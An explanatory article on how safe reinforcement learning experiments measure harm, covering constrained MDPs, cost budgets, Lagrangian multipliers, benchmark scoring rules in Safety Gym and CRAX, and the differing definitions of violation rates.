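# Metrics for safe reinforcement learning: cumulative cost, violation rate and cost-return tradeoffs

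## What does a safe reinforcement learning experiment measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a numerical reward scores what happens, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks harmful or dangerous behaviour. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) names robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising uses, along with training language models to give helpful answers without harmful ones. An experiment produces at least two results, one for the task and one for safety, and the safety result depends on several decisions about how to count harm.

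### A robot among hazards

A common test case is a small simulated robot called Point, which *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced in Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks. Point moves on a flat floor that has a goal area and eight circular hazards. One actuator turns the robot and another drives it forwards or backwards. At each step, its sensors detect where the goal and the hazards are, and the policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, turns those readings into a movement.

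According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation page for the task in a successor library, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, and is negative if it has moved away. The robot earns a bonus for reaching the goal, which then moves to a new place, and the robot continues until 1,000 steps have passed. Those steps make up one episode, and the sum of their rewards is the return. The next episode starts from a new random layout, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a path.

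The hazards are marked areas that the robot can drive across. Each step inside a hazard costs 1 and every other step costs 0, so a robot that spends 12 steps in one hazard and 18 in another has an episodic cost of 30. Ray and colleagues set the budget, the largest average episodic cost the designer allows, at 25, which equals 2.5% of the steps being inside hazards. Agents that they trained on reward alone earned high returns by taking unsafe actions, so return and cost trade off against each other.

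### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the field states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The constrained version adds a cost function and a budget d. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

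maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return and C(π) the expected episodic cost. For the robot, C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀], where cₜ is the cost at step t and E stands for the average over random layouts, random movements and any randomness in the policy itself. (Papers usually write J with a subscript or superscript R or C for these two quantities.) A policy that meets the constraint is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A designer with several kinds of harm in mind can give each its own cost function and budget. Ray and colleagues folded all of theirs into one. Papers from 2026 such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from the same formulation.

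Many papers discount the cost, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines both return and cost this way, whereas Ray and colleagues add up the raw costs. With γ = 0.99, a raw cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps shrinks to about 2.5, so readers need to know whether a budget of 25 limits the raw or the discounted sum.

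The constraint also limits only the average cost. If half of the robot's episodes cost 0 and the other half cost 50, the policy exactly meets a budget of 25. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Experimenters usually cannot compute this expectation because it depends on the true behaviour of the environment, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies is unknown to the learner. In practice, they run a finite number of episodes and average the observed costs.

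### Why cost stays apart from reward

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each hazard step and train on the single total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Raising the penalty is the obvious remedy, but Ray and colleagues argue that no formula can convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty weight before training. The designer has to train with a weight to see its effect. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed weight, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not address safety while the agent is still learning.

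Experiments support the first of these complaints. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran well but incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten training runs per weight. They found that the weight needed to hit a given budget varied with both the task and the budget. The range of usable weights also varies by task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and reports the largest weight up to which mean return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. That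 weight was 1 in a task called DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car steering to goals and 30 for a Point robot doing the same.

Each trial in such a search is a complete training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning in which the search took seven runs for a neural network that had to drop at least half of its parameters. They also argue more generally that anyone can check a trained model against a stated limit, and that loosening the limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against.

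For some requirements, no fixed weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. From the middle it can go to either region; from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing at random between the two options each time solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. With a fixed weight w, the agent earns 1 point per step in the middle and w points per step in either region. If w is above 1, the agent earns most by settling in one region for good. If w is below 1, it earns most by going back and forth between the middle and the regions, which puts half its time in the middle and leaves too little for at least one region. If w is exactly 1, every behaviour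 earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. Giving the two regions different rewards only makes the agent abandon the region with the lower reward.

Even when cost is separate from reward, the designer must still write the cost function, and critics object that a mistake in it would produce an unsafe agent, just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints must be specified, but reply that techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. When avoiding harm is one preference among several, a weighted sum may better describe what the designer wants.

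### How algorithms try to meet the budget

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. It maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, and after each round of policy updates it applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

in which η is a small step size. Cost above the budget raises the multiplier and makes hazards more expensive in the next round; cost below it lowers the multiplier and lets the agent attend more to reward. The code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from a library of safe learning algorithms, has a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and an observed episodic cost of 50. Under the plain rule above, one update lifts λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876, and a following round with a cost of 15 would bring it down to 0.526. The multiplier builds up from past excess, so it reacts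 late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show cost overshooting the budget and oscillating around it during training, and they damp the swings by making λ respond also to the present excess and to its rate of change. The method still needs tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another library, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while small values can leave it over budget.

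Trust-region methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al.) limit how far each update can move the policy. They search within that limit for the best update predicted to keep the policy within the budget.

### Other forms of safety requirement

A limit on expected episodic cost is popular partly for convenience. Cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so the same learning machinery handles both. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that it lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with a large number of safe runs. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven forms of constraint, some of which differ only in whether a limit stays fixed or changes over time. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, treat limits on the probability of high cost and on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over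 the worst fraction of episodes. The main forms look like this for the robot, with illustrative limits:

| What the requirement limits | Condition | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode | Expected episodic cost ≤ d | At most 25 hazard steps per episode on average |
| Probability of a bad episode | P(any unsafe step in the episode) ≤ δ | The robot enters a hazard in at most 5% of episodes |
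| Worst episodes | CVaR of episodic cost ≤ d | The worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 hazard steps |
| Every episode | P(episodic cost ≤ d) = 1 | No episode has more than 25 hazard steps |
| Every step, on average | Expected cost at step t ≤ its limit, for all t | At each point in the episode, at most 2.5% of runs are in a hazard |
| Every step, without exception | P(cost at step t ≤ its limit) = 1, for all t | The robot never enters a hazard |

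These conditions are related, but a budget for one is no guide to a budget for another. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough budget on average cost also limits the probability of a bad episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, builds such a budget into the cost function. An unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1), a safe state costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total over the T+1 states of an episode must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this allows at most δ unsafe states per episode on average. For a 5% limit, the Point robot's budget would fall from 25 to 0.05. Meeting this budget is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the 5% limit. For example, a policy that enters a hazard in 4% of episodes and stays there for 100 steps respects the limit,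 but its expected cost is 4, far above 0.05.

### The choices behind a score

Whoever designs the task first has to decide what counts as cost. In this version of the task, the floor also holds a vase, and knocking it over adds no cost, so a robot can do so and still get a perfect safety score. The next level up has ten vases, and touching or moving them does add cost. Safety Gym can either add different harms together or record a single 1 whenever any of them occurs, so a step that involves two harms may count as 2 or as 1. Papers also sometimes plot an adjusted cost instead of the raw one. In most of their comparisons, Achiam and colleagues plotted the cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, because their algorithm constrained that sum.

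The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If an agent spends 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in a hazard, the episode has a cost of 25, and 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. The episode counts as unsafe if any contact is a violation, but not if the only violation is exceeding a cost budget of at least 25.

The results also depend on when cost is measured. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, which in their runs of 35 million steps is the last 1,750 episodes. Ray and colleagues track episodic cost throughout training and also divide the total cost of training by the number of steps, which includes the cost incurred while the agent was still learning. Stooke and colleagues distinguish a problem that requires only the final policy to be feasible from one that requires every policy during training to be feasible, and an algorithm can solve the first without solving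 the second. An agent can also meet its requirements over the long run without ending on a feasible policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in the two-region problem, an agent whose multiplier keeps changing meets its requirements over the long run, though stopping the process at any given moment may leave a policy that does not.

Researchers average results over the episodes within a training run and over seeds, which are independent runs of one algorithm with different random numbers. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, and Spoor and colleagues used ten. In the experiment by Spoor and colleagues, the standard Lagrangian update reached a mean cost of 9.06 on the robot task with a budget of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.46 across seeds. The mean is within the budget, but a run one standard deviation above it would have a cost of about 11.5.

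Last, a cost needs to be compared with the budget, an agent trained without any constraint, or a rival algorithm. In the same experiment, the update rule of Stooke and colleagues earned a return of 22.34 at a cost of 27.47, while the standard update earned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06. The first return is more than three times as high, but with a budget of 10, its cost is too high to be acceptable.

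## How is episodic cost scored against a budget?

Most papers score a trained agent on its average return and average episodic cost, and check whether the cost is within a budget. The practice comes from the Safety Gym experiments that Ray and colleagues published in 2019. Until then, researchers had no agreed way to compare methods. Some compared cost curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state during training.

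### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues tested agents in 18 environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. The robots are Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. The tasks are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. As described for Point, each step in every environment has a cost of 0 or 1, and the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is compared with a budget of 25.

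Their ranking rule puts every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the budget and have had equal amounts of training, one ranks higher if it is better on return or on cost rate (the average cost per step over all of training) and at least as good on the other measure. The final policy's episodic cost therefore determines whether an agent meets the budget, but doesn't affect its rank among the agents that do.

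Returns and costs differ in size between environments, so Ray and colleagues rescale both before averaging. They divide an agent's return by the return of a reference agent in the same environment. The reference is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. For safety they compute a normalised violation:

max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c,ref − d)

Here J_c is the agent's average episodic cost, J_c,ref is the reference agent's, d is the budget and ε is 0.000001. The numerator is the agent's excess over the budget, which is zero for any agent that meets it. The denominator is the reference agent's excess. The reference agent had no reason to avoid hazards, so a score of 1 means that safety training did not reduce cost. With a budget of 25 and a reference cost of 100, the denominator is 75. An agent with a cost of 70 then scores 45/75 = 0.6, and agents with costs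 of 5 and 24 both score 0.

The ε prevents division by zero when the reference agent meets the budget, but the score is useless in that case. An agent that exceeded the budget by one unsafe step would score one million. The formula suits only environments where ignoring cost leads to a clear violation.

### What the rule makes of CPO

These are the averages over the 18 environments, with three seeds in each:

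| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) with a cost constraint. The methods in the last two rows add a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO and PPO.

CPO kept 78% of PPO's return and removed about 41% of its excess cost. Its return was more than twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian and more than three times that of PPO-Lagrangian. Under the pass-fail rule it still ranks below both, because it did not meet the budget. Ray and colleagues therefore concluded that CPO performs poorly in these environments. They blamed errors in the approximations CPO uses to predict the cost of an update. They noted that their result contradicts the original CPO paper, and inferred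 that its tasks were easier. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned against reading the scores as the best each could achieve.

This verdict is right for a designer with a firm limit, because a robot that removes 41% of the excess is still over the limit. But the averages cover very different outcomes. With the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) at a violation of 0.353. With Doggo, it earned 0.552 at a violation of 1.065, so it exceeded the budget by more than PPO, which ignored cost. PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021 with Doggo, but its normalised return was 0.0. The rule ranks this agent above CPO although it had learned nothing useful about the task, and a robot that stands still on safe ground would also pass.

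The Lagrangian methods do not have a violation of exactly zero either. Ray and colleagues accept an average that is "within noise of zero", which leaves some room for judgement. Part of the violation may come from the formula, because runs below the budget score zero and so do not offset runs above it. Suppose the budget is 25, three seeds end with costs of 20, 25 and 30, and the reference agent has a cost of 100. The mean cost equals the budget, but the scores are 0, 0 and 0.067, with an average of 0.022. That average lies between the two Lagrangian results in the table.

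Normalised violations are also hard to compare between sets of tasks. CPO scored 0.757 on the nine environments with fewer hazards and 0.428 on the nine with more. The reference agent's cost was higher in the environments with more hazards, so CPO's lower score there does not necessarily mean it caused less harm. For example, an excess of 20 steps gives a score of 0.8 when the reference agent's cost is 50 and 0.1 when it is 225.

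### Wins and safe percentages in CRAX

Researchers still use the budget of 25 and the pass mark. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors, which makes large comparisons practical. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, some of which are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, while others require a robot to walk under a low ceiling, stay below a speed limit or keep certain feet off the ground. The experiment compares seven safe algorithms and unconstrained PPO, with 500 million training steps and ten seeds for each. The main text describes scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes them as sums from the training episodes.

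A policy counts as safe if its average episodic cost is below 25. An algorithm wins an environment if it has the highest return among the safe ones. The table gives each algorithm's wins and the percentage of environments in which it was safe, with the most frequent winners first:

| Algorithm | Wins, level 1 | Wins, level 2 | Wins, level 3 | Wins, total | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, overall |
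|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOPID | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| PPOCost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |

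PPOCost subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight. PPOLag is the Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses Stooke and colleagues' more responsive multiplier. PPOSauté lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains. P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over budget, and FOCOPS limits each policy update much as CPO does. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and to reduce cost otherwise.

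Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest of these algorithms. PPOLag stayed within budget in 23 of the 24 environments but won only two, whereas P3O won eight and went over budget in seven. A designer who needs reliability could reasonably choose PPOLag, while one who can check each policy before using it could reasonably choose P3O.

The counts omit the size of each failure and win, which can be seen in the raw scores that Tomilin and colleagues print in an appendix. PPOPID scored 50% at Level 2, but its four failures were narrow, with costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. PPOSauté's cost of 480.5 on the Level 1 speed-limit task also counts as one failure. PPOLag won that task with a return of 2,442.8 against PPOPID's 2,416.0, a lead of about 1%, while FOCOPS won the Level 1 box-pushing task with 64.3, more than twice the return of the next safe algorithm. At Level 3 of Spider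 Lift, in which a six-legged robot has to walk with restricted feet off the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 there, so no safe algorithm had really learned to walk.

Both of PPO's wins come from environments where it happened to stay within the budget while ignoring cost. Its cost was 20.2 at Level 1 of the low-ceiling task and 21.8 at Level 2 of a task with hazards along a path. A win in such an environment is evidence of good reward learning but little evidence of how well an algorithm handles a constraint.

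Some algorithms' advantages over others also depend on settings unrelated to safety. In a smaller test on Level 1 box-pushing, with three seeds and 300 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPOLag could change its policy in one update. Its return rose from 25.3 to 81.2 at almost the same cost, well above the 50.3 for FOCOPS.

### The cliff at the budget

At Level 1 of the CRAX goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPOLag had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Their costs differed by only 0.2 per episode, but FOCOPS exceeded the budget, so PPOLag won the environment with a return about 8% lower. In the smaller test, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 with the same settings and would have passed.

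Near misses like this are expected because, when more hazard steps bring more reward, the best feasible policy uses its whole budget. A well-functioning algorithm's cost should therefore be close to 25, and small random differences determine whether it falls above or below. In the tests of different settings, PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget on the goal and box-pushing tasks in all but one case. A strict pass mark can fail such an algorithm while passing one that stays far below the budget and earns little reward.

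The result can also depend on whether a cost equal to the budget counts as safe. The usual constraint allows it, but CRAX requires a cost below the budget. At Level 3 of a robot arm task, CRPO had the highest return of the algorithms near the budget, 140.0, at a cost that rounds to 25.0. It counted as unsafe, so FOCOPS won with a return of 125.4.

An algorithm's implementation can make a larger difference. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, compared its versions of several algorithms with older ones under the same budget of 25. On the Point goal task, its PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget, with a cost 1.50 times the limit, while OpenAI's version stayed within it at 0.77 times.

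### Is a cost below the budget harmless?

Once cost is below the budget, reducing it further improves neither the normalised violation nor the safe percentage. At Level 1 of the CRAX goal task, PPOCost had a cost of 10.2, less than half of PPOLag's 24.9, but ranked below PPOLag because its return was 27.1 against 34.3.

Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, at which the system is safe enough and reducing the measured quantity further does not make it usefully safer. The budget marks that point. For the same reason, they prefer a constraint to treating safety as a second objective to improve indefinitely.

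The argument is convincing when the limit comes from knowledge about harm, such as a load that a bridge can bear with a margin to spare. It is weaker for a budget of 25 hazard steps. Ray and colleagues describe the budget as a setting a human selects, and they offer no evidence that the first 25 steps are harmless. For harm during training, they argue that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, so they count all cost, including the part below the budget. On that view, reducing a final policy's cost from 25 to 5 prevents as much harm as reducing it from 45 to 25, but only the second reduction lowers the normalised violation.

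Other benchmarks keep more of this information. Ji and colleagues divide cost by the budget, so a reader can see how much of it an agent has used. They still treat lower values as better only above 1.00, and highlight the policy with the highest return among those that comply. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, set the target cost to zero and divide an agent's cost by that of unconstrained TRPO, without subtracting a budget. Every avoided unsafe step then improves the score. With a budget of 25 and an unconstrained agent whose cost is 100, the scores compare as follows:

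| Episodic cost | Meets budget | Normalised violation | Cost ÷ budget | Cost ÷ unconstrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 24 | Yes | 0 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 26 | No | 0.013 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 | No | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | No | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The score in the last column has no sudden jump, but it also has no passing threshold, so a designer with a real limit would still need the raw cost. Zhao and colleagues found that CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely reached zero violations even when trained for it. A strict pass-fail rule at zero would therefore fail nearly all of them and could not distinguish better methods from worse ones.

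### Equal costs for unequal harms

When the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, a robot that touches the edge of a hazard incurs the same cost for that step as one that drives through the centre. In Safety Gym's button task, pressing a wrong button and hitting a moving obstacle also incur the same cost.

The sum also doesn't reflect how unsafe steps are grouped. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths of similar total cost around a forbidden zone. The agent stays in the zone for eight steps in a row on one path and at most three on the other. They argue that long violations do more harm than a few short ones. This is plausible for overheating, where damage builds up, but less so for a collision, where the first contact may do most of the damage.

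Several CRAX tasks use graded costs instead. In the goal task, the cost of a round hazard is highest at its centre and falls linearly to zero at its rim. In the path task, Tomilin and colleagues make the cost proportional to the square of the depth, so a foot halfway into a hazard costs a quarter of the maximum. Graded costs reflect severity better but make the budget harder to interpret. If the maximum cost per step is 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 steps at the centre of a hazard in either task. Halfway in, it allows 50 steps in the goal task and 100 in the path task.

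### Discounted training and undiscounted scores

Many algorithms train on discounted costs, while benchmarks score the undiscounted sum. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, define their constraint with a discount and train with γ = 0.99, but report undiscounted costs. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks set their budget as an undiscounted sum, and requires the budget to be on the same scale as the cost it limits. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Applying a budget of 25 to that sum allows about a quarter of steps to be unsafe if they are evenly spread, ten times the 2.5% intended for a 1,000-step episode.

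Converting the budget requires an assumption about when costs occur. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that they are spread evenly and uses

discounted budget = f(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ),

where f is the allowed share of unsafe steps and N is the number of steps in an episode. For 25 steps in 1,000, f is 0.025, which gives the figure of about 2.5 mentioned earlier.

The conversion fails when unsafe steps are bunched together. The discounted sum of 25 unsafe steps is 22.2 if they all come at the start of the episode, almost nine times the converted budget of 2.5, and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. A robot that avoids hazards for the first 500 steps and spends the other 500 inside them has a discounted cost of 0.65, measured from the start of the episode. This is well within the converted budget, but the robot's undiscounted cost of 500 is 20 times the budget used for scoring.

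The mismatch also affects theoretical guarantees. CPO's guarantee bounds how far an update can push the discounted cost over its budget. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls this framework "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted" and derives a similar bound for the long-run average cost per step, which is closer to what benchmarks score.

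An algorithm can use discounting in some of its calculations and still aim for the undiscounted budget. The CRAX methods that adjust a multiplier or penalty do so by comparing cost with the budget divided by the episode length, so a budget of 25 over a 1,000-step episode becomes 0.025 per step. This helps explain why so many of their final costs are close to 25, even though other parts of training use a discount.

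### Short episodes

Episodic cost is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, so an agent can lower it by ending the episode early. Suppose the budget is 25 and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. A walking robot that is unsafe in 20% of its steps but falls after 100, which ends the episode, has a cost of 20 and passes. Another robot is unsafe in only 3% of its steps, but it fails because it walks for all 1,000 and its cost reaches 30. Safety Gym avoids this problem because every episode has the same length.

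Eckel and colleagues found a case of this in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit and the episode can end early. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, an algorithm that discourages violations with a barrier-shaped penalty, but its episodes were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues then divided the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode length and averaged the worst results. On this measure, where lower is safer, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.85 and SAC-LB 0.76. By the end of training, TRPO-Lagrangian was the safer of the two. Its final policies had an average cost of 15.1, within the budget of 25, while those of SAC-LB averaged 369.33.

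Final scores can be ambiguous for the same reason. In CRAX, an episode ends when the robot falls. On the Level 1 speed-limit task, FOCOPS passed with a cost of 3.1, but its return of 228.3 was less than a tenth of PPOLag's. The humanoid may have moved slowly and carefully, or it may have fallen soon after the start. Both are consistent with these averages, but reporting the average episode length and the cost per step would show which happened. Another remedy is to add a cost for the fall itself, as Tomilin and colleagues do in the path task.

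A fixed budget is also stricter for tasks with longer planned episodes. CRAX applies the same budget of 25 to 200-step episodes for the robot arm and 2,000-step episodes for box-pushing. If each unsafe step costs 1, the arm may be unsafe for 12.5% of a full episode and the box-pushing robot for only 1.25%.

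## What do different violation rates count?

Many papers report a violation rate alongside average cost, but they don't all define it the same way. It can be the fraction of steps, time or whole episodes in violation. An episode can count as a violation if it contains a single unsafe step, or only if its total cost exceeds the budget. The same policy can therefore have a violation rate of 0%, 2% or 100%, depending on the definition.

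### Four rates with one name

The formulas below describe N episodes. Episode i has Tᵢ steps, of which uᵢ are unsafe, and a total cost of Cᵢ. The budget is d.

The step violation rate is the average share of unsafe steps in an episode:

step rate = (1/N) Σ uᵢ/Tᵢ

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used it to compare five safe algorithms with TD3, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. In one of their six tasks, a four-legged robot earns more reward by running faster, but every step above a speed limit is unsafe. After training, TD3 broke the limit in 95.34% of steps and a Lagrangian method in 27.17%. Their own algorithm, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), corrects risky actions before the robot carries them out, and it broke the limit in 0.63% of steps.

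This formula gives short episodes as much weight as long ones. Suppose one episode ends in a crash at step 10, its only unsafe step, and another lasts 1,000 steps, one of them unsafe. The formula gives an average of 5.05%, whereas dividing all unsafe steps by all steps gives about 0.2%.

The time violation rate replaces steps with durations:

time rate = (1/N) Σ vᵢ/τᵢ

Here vᵢ is the time spent in violation and τᵢ is the length of the episode. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) used this rate to compare penalty weights for a simulated nuclear plant. The agent had to follow changing power demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. With a multiplier learned during training, the plant was outside a limit 0.15% of the time, compared with 37% for a fixed weight of 0.1 and 0.33% for the best of five fixed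 weights.

Step and time violation rates are equal when all steps last equally long, but they can differ widely if a robot makes decisions more often when it is in danger. If a robot spends 90 seconds in the open, making one decision per second, and 10 seconds too close to an obstacle, making ten decisions per second, then about 53% of its steps are unsafe but only 10% of its time is.

Episode violation rates count whole episodes. One version counts every episode that contains an unsafe step:

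any-unsafe-step rate = (number of episodes with uᵢ ≥ 1)/N

In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate over 100 test episodes to compare their algorithm with five others on tasks in which several agents must avoid collisions. The rate depends on what the cost function marks as unsafe. In one of their running tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot is within a set distance of a wall, so an episode can count as a violation without a crash.

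The other version counts episodes that exceed the budget:

over-budget rate = (number of episodes with Cᵢ > d)/N

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of updating a Lagrange multiplier by the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds a budget of 25. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of test episodes over budget, with the budget drawn at random for each test. The "violation frequency" in *CSPO* (2026) is the share of training epochs whose average cost is over budget.

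The table applies these definitions to three invented policies. Episodes last 1,000 steps of equal length, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25.

| Unsafe steps | Average cost | Step or time rate | Any-unsafe-step rate | Over-budget rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every episode | 20 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 40 in half of episodes, none in the rest | 20 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 in 5% of episodes, none in the rest | 20 | 2% | 5% | 5% |

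### Safe on average, but still in violation

All three policies meet an average-cost budget of 25. The policy with 20 unsafe steps in every episode also stays within the budget in each episode. Its any-unsafe-step rate is still 100%, the worst possible, because that rate counts every episode with at least one unsafe step, while the budget permits some.

A policy can also meet the budget on average but exceed it in many episodes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested final policies on a simulated swimming robot. TRPO with Stooke and colleagues' multiplier had an average cost of 21.34, within the budget of 25, but 37.85% of its episodes violated the budget. With the new multiplier, which uses a method from control engineering for cancelling disturbances, the average cost was slightly lower, at 19.03, but the violation rate fell to 12.16%.

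*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy chosen during learning has an expected cost within the budget. This probability is over the randomness of learning and of the models that the algorithm samples, so a probability of 95% would not mean that 95% of episodes stay within the budget.

Training can target individual episodes instead. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses an objective under which episodes with few violations cannot offset episodes with many. On the No Killing task, with a budget of one violation per episode, the trained agent stayed within the budget in 99.6% of episodes. In another comparison, an agent trained this way committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the Lagrangian agent with the most similar return.

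### From steps to episodes

A step rate cannot tell a designer how many episodes will pass without incident, because that depends on how the unsafe steps cluster. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is unsafe and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If violations are independent, the share of episodes with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

Now suppose that unsafe steps come in runs of 100, with at most one run per episode. The average number of unsafe steps per episode is still 0.1, but each affected episode has 100 of them, so only 0.1/100, or 0.1%, of episodes are affected. The step rate is 0.01% in both cases.

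For episodes of equal length T, the general relation is

any-unsafe-step rate = step rate × T / m,

where m is the average number of unsafe steps in an affected episode. Since m can be anything from 1 to T, a step rate of 0.01% is compatible with any episode rate from 0.01% to 10%.

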